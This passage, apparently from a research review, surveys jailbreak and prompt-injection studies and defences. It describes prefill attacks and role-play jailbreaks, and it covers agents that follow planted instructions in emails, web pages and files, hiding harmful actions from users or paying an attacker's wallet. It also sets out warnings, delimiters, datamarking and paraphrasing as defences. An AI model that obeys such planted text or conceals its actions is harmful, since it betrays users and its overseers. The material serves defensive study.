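In both the Llama and Gemma models the researchers examined, $D_k$ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

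Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can supply the opening of its response this way. Someone using a chat box can only try to word the prompt so that a compliant opening is more likely. This account therefore overlaps with the one based on competing objectives, and adds a reason why the first words matter so much.

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write example answers for a model don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon learns not to begin harmful ones, so the ratings rarely affect how it would continue them.

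*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds a mathematical reason why most of the learning happens at the start of a refusal. Ordinary supervised training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal starts with a probability of 10% and a later word, given everything before it, has 99%, the pushes are 0.9 and 0.01, so the first word gets 90 times as much. Later words already have high probabilities because the base model can finish a refusal that someone else has begun.

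Their theorem assumes that later probabilities come close to 1. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening. They accept that these values fall short of the assumption, but argue that about 0.5 is already high for open-ended text. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the mechanism probably explains only some of the concentration.

Whether a model complies with a harmful request can still depend on the opening words of its answer. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) covers 50 openly available models from six developers, including recent reasoning models. Supplying the start of the answer produced harmful responses from all of them, often in more than 95% of cases.

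Lyu and colleagues revise the account in one respect. They placed a short harmful passage partway through a model's refusal and let the model continue. The model could switch to a harmful answer even after refusing at length. A model may therefore need to be able to recover at any point in its answer, and a longer or firmer opening won't give it that ability.

Changes to safety training can reduce this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. The retrained models were also less likely to produce unsafe text when someone else wrote the opening of their response.

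### Recognising harm without refusing

Recent studies of models' internal states suggest that models often detect the harm in a request even when a jailbreak works. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a character and a story. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and took the difference between the average internal states for the two groups.

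Let $r$ be that difference for plain requests and $\delta$ the difference when the same requests appear inside the role-play. Their score is essentially

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

which is close to 1 if the role-play leaves the distinction between harmful and harmless intact and close to 0 if it removes it. In successful attacks, the score stayed high at the words of the request but dropped at the tokens just before the answer begins. The model still registered the harm, but less of that information reached the place where the answer starts.

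Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the internal states at that place to undo part of the change, and the models went back to refusing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. They found the pattern in three model families, though mainly with four role-plays they wrote themselves.

Other jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (2026) compares three known types and finds that one weakens the model's internal signal for refusal but not its signal for harm. Another, which disguises the request as a programming task, weakens both. The third lowers the harm signal but raises the refusal signal, and it still succeeds, so a refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. In two of the three types, both signals return strongly once the model is writing its answer, but by then it is already committed to complying.

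*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that signs of harm in a model's internal state get clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signs were clearest at special tokens the researchers inserted into the answer, and much fainter at the words the model was writing. Dong and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and action in agents that obeyed planted instructions.

### What a jailbreak costs now

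The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how hard current products are to jailbreak by having experts attack them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the work required had increased. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, and over 7 hours for another released six months later.

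In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports the cost of finding jailbreaks. It ran the same automated attacks against four leading models in July, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. Finding a jailbreak that was universal in every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker might do it for less.

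Both organisations tested whole products, which can include filters and monitoring, so the robustness they found can't all be attributed to refusal training. AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness among agents, and it attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into defences. Wei and colleagues were apparently right that scale alone would not fix the problem. They also suggested that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing training methods. That may still be true, but the effort needed to find one now varies more than a hundredfold.

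### Why a planted instruction can look like ordinary work

Unlike a request for a weapon, a planted instruction often involves an action that is harmless in itself. For example, an agent sorting a user's inbox might follow an instruction in a marketing email to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read. Marking messages as read is normally part of the task, but here it is harmful because the message matters, the user hasn't seen it, and a stranger chose the action.

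This example comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that resemble the agent's task. In another example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug instead adds a hidden way into the software. Checking whether an action fits the task doesn't help here, because both the task and the attack involve editing code.

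The user may not notice the attack either. Most people read an agent's final reply and not the record of its actions, so an attack that also shapes the reply can stay hidden. The owner of the inbox, for example, gets a summary that doesn't mention the deadline.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes to measure how often such attacks succeed. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, and government institutes and several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, took part in the project. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

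In each scenario, the agent was partway through a harmless task, and the participant could write one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take the harmful action, which a program checked, and hide this from the user in its final reply, which a model checked.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-using agents were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

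Even with a success rate of 0.5%, at least one attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. At least one worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The number of successes against each model also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

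The conditions favoured the attackers. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker often wouldn't. The organisers also asked for filters to be switched off, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many agents now use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for this kind of attack, in which the attacker gets only one chance to place text.

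In another respect the headline rates are too low, because an attack usually didn't count as a success if the agent failed to hide it. An agent that deletes a user's files has still done harm, even if the user finds out afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also tended to work on other models. The organisers reran 44 of these attacks, which succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests that many models share a weakness.

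Text that imitated the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate of any strategy, as you would expect from role confusion. But its rate was 4.3%, only slightly higher than those of the next two strategies.

The competition tested models from late 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers added for the reruns, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, most recently in August 2026.

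### Demonstrations and attacks found in use

Competitions show what attackers could do. Khodayari and Acharya (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that earlier research mostly demonstrated such attacks in controlled settings, which left their real-world impact unclear.

Many published cases are also demonstrations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser, that Manifold Security disclosed in July 2026. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, this would happen silently.

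Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical with that setting on. Its demonstration showed what an attacker could reach, but is not evidence that a theft had occurred. The case is not prompt injection in the usual sense, because nobody planted any text. The instruction came from the product itself and only the click that triggered it was faked, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have obeyed it.

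Attackers have started to use planted instructions themselves. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the internet infrastructure company found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions. These were meant to make the AI system that checks for malicious code give a false verdict, rather than to steal data. Cloudflare then added varying amounts of similar text to scripts and measured how far it changed different models' judgements.

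Two other campaigns targeted agents that browse the web. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with instructions hidden from human visitors. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, with payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Programmers sometimes need to buy licences, so this too could pass for an ordinary step in the task.

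Mascellino names no victims and reports no response from the developers of the affected models. The evidence about the likely damage comes from Zscaler's own test, in which it sent an agent to the site using 26 different models in turn. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told agents to treat it as the real one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rated the fake as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave the models the genuine site, none of them made that mistake.

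## Do written warnings and safety reminders work?

The DeBank test showed that adding text to a prompt can stop an attack without changing the model. Developers will rarely have the genuine version of what an attacker has faked, but they can always add a warning.

The simplest warning is a set of rules in the system prompt. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses a typical set as a baseline, in which the model is described as a responsible, safety-aware assistant that must refuse harmful, illegal or unethical requests. Such rules rely on the model's training to follow instructions, which many jailbreaks also exploit. In 2023 researchers tried several ways to make these warnings more effective.

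### Reminders, priorities and sample refusals

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put the user's message between two reminders. The first tells ChatGPT to answer the query responsibly and to avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats most of this. The name comes from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue people leave themselves to help them stick to a behaviour. Many jailbreaks work by telling a model that it is in a special mode without rules. The researchers hoped that reminders around the whole message would set a responsible mode that the user's text could not easily override.

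One study tested safety reminders against 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website, combined with 10 harmful requests, such as one for a blackmail letter. The reminders reduced the attack success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. Two reminders worked better than one, and a single reminder worked better before the message than after it. In a separate test on extracting private email addresses, the reminders did little against attacks that faked ChatGPT's agreement to drop its rules. Those attacks still succeeded 80.0% of the time on the more common type of address, down from 93.2%.

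The reminders hardly changed ChatGPT's scores on ordinary tasks such as summarising and translating. The largest drop, about four percentage points, was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, possibly because the reminders made ChatGPT choose the cautious answer "neutral" more often. ChatGPT also used more words to tell users how responsible it was.

The reminders helped much less on Vicuna, an open model whose makers had put little emphasis on safety training. The attack success rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder can work only if the model has already learned the values it appeals to.

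Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, thought the reminders stressed safety without making clear whether it matters more than being helpful. They tried to settle this conflict between training aims, which *Jailbroken* describes, by stating in the prompt that safety comes first. They also added two worked examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Each answer follows a short note on whether answering would break the rule. The model learns to write such notes too, and a developer can hide them from users.

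They tested both methods on 1,000 combinations of a jailbreak and a harmful question.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |

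Goal prioritisation did better on every model, but it is hard to say how much the stated priority contributed, because the researchers did not test it on its own, without the examples or the notes. Removing only the examples raised the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 10.8%, and removing only the notes raised it to 10.5%. The lowest rates are also uncertain, because the classifier that judged the answers was about 96% accurate, so a rate of 2% or 3% is no larger than its likely error.

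The Vicuna results are more informative, because the largest version went from 68.2% to 19.2%. A model with little safety training can therefore still follow a safety rule if the prompt spells out what to do. This suggests Xie and colleagues' explanation is at best incomplete. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are easier to protect with a prompt because they are better at following instructions, though that ability also helps attackers.

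The weaker models also lost more of their usefulness. On one set of harmless questions, the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 72.5% to 50.0% for Vicuna 7B and from 96.3% to 87.5% for ChatGPT. On a second set of questions, ChatGPT lost only one point.

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used examples alone as a defence (a different Wei from the first author of *Jailbroken*). Before the user's message, the developer inserts one or two sample exchanges in which someone makes a harmful request and the model refuses. Because models imitate examples in the prompt, these refusals should make another more likely.

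To explain why so few might be enough, the researchers treat the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of answering,

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the harmful way. Suppose that each sample refusal is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_S$ as under $P_H$. Then after $k$ refusals, the odds that the model answers in the harmful way are at most

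$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, e^{-k\Delta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 10%, the odds of the unsafe way of answering start at 1 to 9. If each example refusal is ten times as likely under the safe way as under the unsafe way, one example lowers the odds to 1 to 90 and a second lowers them to 1 to 900.

The same reasoning applies when an attacker inserts examples of a model complying, and the paper reports an 81% success rate for that attack on GPT-4. The argument also holds only if the wording of a request does not itself shift the odds, but a jailbreak seems to do just that. So the formula explains why sample refusals could help, but does not reliably predict how much they will help against a particular attack.

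In one experiment, adding sample refusals to the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-2 from 21% to zero. The attacks were strings of characters that an automated search had found using other models. Wei, Wang and colleagues also report no loss on standard tests of language understanding and conversation. Those tests contain few harmless requests that look harmful, which are the requests a prompt full of refusals seems most likely to make a model wrongly refuse. Zhang and colleagues' prompt may carry less of this risk because it also includes a harmless question with an answer.

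The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but researchers still use the methods as baselines. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests a newer type of language model with Xie and colleagues' original wording, which tells the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT" even though it is not ChatGPT. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* instead uses "self-reminder" for feedback that the model writes about its previous response and that is added to later prompts. Two results for "self-reminder" may therefore describe different defences.

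### Warning an agent about what it reads

Telling a model to refuse harmful requests does little against planted instructions that look like ordinary work, so a warning for agents has to specify which text has authority. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They built 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, setting up software and organising files, and 56 attack scenarios, such as stealing login keys or installing a malicious package. They planted the instructions where the agent was likely to look, including in files, file names and program output.

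Without any defence, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models, as scored by a judge model. The rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Claude's rate is misleading because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs.

The researchers compared defences using 20 of the attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents had proved especially vulnerable, since a defence can only help where attacks would otherwise succeed. They ran five fairly small or cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B.

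| Defence | What it changes | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58.2% |
| Anti-injection instructions | Tells the agent to obey only the user's task, with a reminder after every output | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Puts markers around each output to show where it came from | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Has the agent's own model rewrite each output as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Has a separate model check each output and block suspicious ones | 43.8% |
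| Llama Guard | The same, with a different model | 44.0% |

The anti-injection prompt, which used written instructions, reduced attack success the most, by 43.9 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for delimiters and 16.3 for paraphrasing. But it also put the user's task in brackets and told the agent to follow only the bracketed text. The delimiter defence added a sentence after each output telling the agent not to follow instructions from untrusted data. Both defences combined a warning with a change of layout, so the results don't show how much the warning or the layout contributed.

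The benefit varied a lot between models. The anti-injection instructions cut attack success by 68.6 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and with them only 1.4% of attacks worked on Qwen3-4B. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

The effect on utility, the share of user tasks completed, was even less consistent. The anti-injection instructions raised it by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. The gains may have come because an agent that ignores planted instructions has more of its limited steps left for the user's task. With delimiters, GPT-4o-mini's utility fell by 3.6 points and Gemma's by 18.3.

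These results come from a deliberately difficult subset, so the 43.9-point reduction does not apply to the full benchmark, where attacks succeeded only 19.6% of the time without a defence. Four of the five models also have results for the three prompt-based defences on only seven of the ten tasks, while for three of those four models the figures without a defence cover all ten. This mismatch probably makes the defences look slightly worse than they are, because the three missing tasks had lower attack success rates in the full benchmark than any of the other seven.

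A larger concern is the judge's accuracy. People checked a sample of runs that overrepresented difficult cases and thought the attack had worked in 60 of them, but the judge had missed 24 of those. The true attack success rates may therefore be higher, both with and without defences.

### How the warnings compare with other defences

Nguyen and colleagues also tested two programs, based on earlier systems called Progent and CaMeL, that limit which commands an agent may run. Both use the user's request to determine which actions to allow. Neither clearly reduced attack success on any of the five models tested. With the program based on Progent, attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. That program also cut the share of completed tasks by roughly two thirds to three quarters on three other models.

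This is not strong evidence against limiting what agents can do. Progent and CaMeL were designed for agents with a fixed set of tools, whereas these agents could type almost any command. The researchers had to adapt Progent and did not attempt to reproduce the whole of CaMeL, so their versions could fail even if the originals work.

Retraining gave better results. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist prompt injection, reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70 billion.

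The larger version of SecAlign eliminated 74% of successful attacks, and the anti-injection instructions eliminated 75%. These figures are hard to compare because the retrained models faced a broader set of 20 tasks, and the researchers did not try the instructions on the same Llama models. A fair comparison would test the ordinary and retrained models on the same tasks, with and without the warning. It could also show whether the two defences work better together.

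The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. The researchers repeated attacks that had worked on their simple agent in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents. Only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since an attack that succeeds once can fail on another run. Still, a warning that prevents many attacks on a simple agent may prevent fewer in a finished product, because fewer would succeed there even without the warning.

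### Which models benefit from a stronger warning

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security firm HiddenLayer, tested warnings on more models and more recent ones in *IH-BENCHMARK*. Their benchmark has 2,688 scenarios. Of these, 2,323 contain two conflicting instructions, where either the user contradicts a rule in the system prompt or a tool's output contradicts the user. A model complies if it follows the instruction with higher authority. The other 365 contain no conflict and test whether the model can do the task.

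The researchers tested 32 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Mean compliance with the system prompt was 84.6% when user messages conflicted with it, and mean compliance with the user was 69.6% when tool output conflicted with the user's instructions. Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 92.7% in the first case but only 61.2% in the second, so a model that keeps to its system prompt when a user contradicts it may still follow instructions in a web page.

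Most of the planted instructions were harmless, such as a request to add an emoji, so the benchmark is a good test of whether models distinguish instructions by their source rather than by how dangerous they look. Mean compliance was 80.3% when the instruction in the tool output was to leak information, 49.8% when it was to change the format of the answer, and 45.9% when it was to answer in another language, as in the letter from Montreal. These results are roughly what you would expect if, as Ye and colleagues argue, models mainly recognise familiar attacks.

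The benchmark has three levels of warning, defined differently for each of the two kinds of conflict. When the user challenges the system prompt, level 1 only states a rule, such as not using a certain word. Level 2 adds that the model should ignore attempts to override the rule or get round it with encodings. Level 3 also gives the exact refusal the model should use.

On matched scenarios, mean compliance rose from 78.3% at level 1 to 93.2% at level 2, then fell to 85.0% at level 3. To pass at level 3, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so one that politely declined in its own words failed. The fall therefore does not mean that stronger warnings backfire. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, but this may reflect its ability to follow a script more than its willingness to break the rule. Between levels 1 and 2, where the standard was the same, every configuration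 improved except Grok 4.20 with reasoning, which already scored 96%.

When tool output conflicts with the user's instructions, the level 1 system prompt has no warning, the level 2 prompt includes a brief note that tool outputs are untrusted, and the level 3 prompt includes a detailed warning about prompt injection. Mean compliance rose from 63.4% at level 1 to 69.3% at level 2 and 76.2% at level 3, but results again varied widely around these averages.

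| Configuration | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 63.5% | 78.0% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 51.3% | 68.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 51.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
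| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |

No configuration scored lower with the detailed warning than with no warning. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not improve because they scored 100% throughout. Five other configurations had plenty of room to improve but gained less than four points: Nova 2 Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash, Grok 4.20 without reasoning and two large Qwen 3 models. A low starting score does not show whether a warning will help, since Grok 4.20 with reasoning started at about 31%, the same as Nova 2 Lite, but gained more.

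Warnings seem to work better when the model reasons more. McCauley and colleagues tested seven models at more than one reasoning setting, and in all seven the detailed warning eliminated a larger share of failures when the model reasoned more. It eliminated 84% of failures with reasoning and 5% without for Grok 4.20, and 85% and 28% for Gemma 4 26B. The differences were small for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and the benchmark was not designed to test the effect of reasoning. But the results fit with Zhang and colleagues' finding that their warning worked better when the model wrote a note before answering.

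Warnings also made models less sensitive to how an attacker presented an instruction. The most elaborate presentation imitated the end of the tool output and asked the model to switch tasks. Without a warning, mean compliance was 14.8 points lower for this presentation than for a plain instruction. The detailed warning reduced the gap to 7.9 points, but even with that warning, Nova 2 Lite resisted the most elaborate presentation only 17.9% of the time.

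When models resisted a planted instruction, they usually still completed the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 such responses, a judge rated 79% as completing the task fully and another 17% as completing most of it.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

The warnings in INFUSE eliminated about 75% of successful attacks, whereas the detailed warning in IH-Benchmark eliminated only about 35% of failures against tool output. One possible reason is that the INFUSE agents got a reminder after every output, right next to any planted instruction, while the models in IH-Benchmark got one warning in the system prompt. But the models, tasks and attacks also differed. Qwen3-4B did very well with the INFUSE warning, while Qwen 3 235B gained nothing from the one in IH-Benchmark. Finding out why would require testing both warnings on both models.

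These figures all come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence. Warnings often help against such attacks, but how much they help depends heavily on the model. Zverev and colleagues' system prompt likewise helped GPT-4 far more than the open models. So a developer has to test a warning on the exact model and settings the product will use. Turning off reasoning in Grok 4.20 to save money, for example, would remove nearly all of the warning's benefit.

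## Can marking or rearranging the text keep data from being obeyed?

A warning not to follow instructions in untrusted text only helps if the model can tell which text is untrusted. Several prompt-based defences try to make that text easier to identify by changing how it looks or what comes after it. The letter from Montreal, which the customer wants translated into Spanish, is a convenient test because its last sentence is harmless but sounds like an instruction.

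| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | `Please reply in French.` |
| Delimiters | `<< Please reply in French. >>` |
| Sandwich | `Please reply in French.` `Remember, you are translating the above text into Spanish.` |
| Datamarking | `Please^reply^in^French.` |
| Encoding | `UGxlYXNlIHJlcGx5IGluIEZyZW5jaC4=` |
| Paraphrasing | `The sender would like the reply to be in French.` |
| Changing separators | `==BEGIN 7f3a91== Please reply in French. ==END 7f3a91==`, with a new code next time |

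In practice, the application would treat the whole letter this way, not just one sentence.

### Delimiters

Delimiters are markers that the application puts before and after the untrusted text. The system prompt explains them and tells the model never to obey anything between them. The delimiters show the model where the untrusted text starts and ends, but the model still has to apply the rule to every sentence inside.

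In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested this at Microsoft on 1,000 documents. Each contained an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword, and an attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. About 60% of the attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A written warning alone barely helped, but a warning with delimiters cut the rate by about half. Delimiters also helped in the agent tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

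Hines and colleagues still advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns them can fake the end of the document. The application can delete any copies of the delimiters from the document before adding its own, but this only stops attacks that use them.

### Repeating the task

The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. In the short tutorial *Sandwich Defense*, Schulhoff credits the idea to someone called Altryne and shows it on a translation prompt. The defence doesn't indicate which text is untrusted, but it reminds the model of its task just before it answers. It works only if the model follows the reminder rather than any instruction in the untrusted text.

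Agents need the reminder more than once. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version in which the application restates the task in a new user message after every tool response, so the prompt gets longer with each step.

Schulhoff gives no success rates, but there is good evidence that where the defensive instructions go matters. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a description of prompt injection and how to handle it. Putting this description in the system prompt barely changed the attack success rate, which was 98.2% with it and 98.4% without it. The rate fell to 63.4% when they put it after the email containing the attack.

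*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compares several layout methods on GPT-4 across seven tasks, such as detecting spam and summarising. In each attack, the attacker tried to replace the user's task with another. The score measures how closely GPT-4's output matched what it produced when given the attacker's task directly, so a lower score means a better defence.

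| Defence | Mean score | Lowest for any user task | Highest for any user task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Delimiters | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Sandwich | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Delimiters and the sandwich did worst on summarising, where they hardly helped. The sandwich also made GPT-4's summaries worse when there was no attack, apparently because the model treated the reminder as data instead of an instruction and summarised it too.

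The experiment put the data in the user's message, as Zverev and colleagues did, so the scores probably overstate how vulnerable GPT-4 would be to attacks in text from a web page.

### Marking or encoding the whole text

Hines and colleagues use the name Spotlighting for delimiters and two stronger methods. The stronger methods put a signal throughout the untrusted text instead of only at its ends.

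The first, datamarking, replaces every space in the data with a special character, and the system prompt explains what the character means. A mark next to each word then shows the model that it is reading data, even in the middle of a long letter. The model must be able to read the text in this form and leave the marks out of its translation.

The second method encodes the whole text, for example in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Encoded text looks nothing like the system prompt, but the model has to decode it accurately and then avoid obeying any instructions in it.

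When models summarised a document, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to 3.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 40% to 0% on an older OpenAI model. When they answered questions about a document, the rates with datamarking were 8.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4. Encoding did better than datamarking on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with rates of 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions.

The encoding result may overstate how well encoding works as a defence, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, and a model that misreads a document may also miss the attack in it. GPT-4 read encoded text well on most tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on any of four ordinary language tests.

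Some later papers misstate which text Spotlighting marks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes it as marking *trusted* text and asking the model to pay more attention to that text, but Hines and colleagues mark the *untrusted* text. The difference matters because an attacker who copies a mark of trust gains authority, while one who adds datamarks only makes their text look more like data. The same 2025 paper also reports that adaptive attackers beat Spotlighting.

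### Does Spotlighting work by making text harder to read?

Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why Spotlighting helps. One reason may be that a model identifies where text came from more by its style than by its label, as the role-confusion experiments suggest. Datamarking changes the look of every phrase, while delimiters only add a label at each end of the text.

Shi and colleagues' version of Spotlighting inserts a special token every eight characters, and they concluded that it works mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar pieces. They expect it to be weaker in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word. If they are right, Spotlighting works more by making instructions harder to recognise than by showing the model where text came from.

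In that case, a model that is better at reading broken-up text might get less protection. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They used three automated methods to write attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The best attacks from each method succeeded 82% to 98% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Spotlighting reduced this to between 0% and 3%. On the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro, they succeeded 3% to 33% of the time with Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.0, Spotlighting was only marginally successful.

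But the test also changed between versions, from an assistant that reads email to one that reads calendar events, so the model may not explain the whole difference. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, some of the protection came from the model giving no answer. With Spotlighting, it returned an empty response to 68% of the prompts in one set of attacks, compared with 8% without.

### Paraphrasing

In paraphrasing, a model rewrites the untrusted text before the main model reads it. This is meant to destroy the exact wording or layout that an attack depends on, but it doesn't show the main model where the text came from. The rewriting model must also keep the content without obeying any instructions in it, which is the same problem the main model had.

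A good paraphrase can turn a command into a report of what someone wants, as in the table. That is fine for a summary but bad for a translation, because the customer wants to know what the firm wrote. In the GPT-4 comparison, paraphrasing gave the best protection, but the score for correcting grammar without an attack fell from 0.48 to 0.01. A drop is expected, since paraphrasing a sentence can remove the mistakes the model is supposed to correct.

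Paraphrasing can also leave the planted instruction intact. On both versions of Gemini 1.5, it reduced the success rates of two of the three attack methods to 1% or less, but the third still succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. This may be because the third method writes attacks in ordinary language, which can survive rewriting, although one of the other two also uses ordinary language.

### Separators that change with every request

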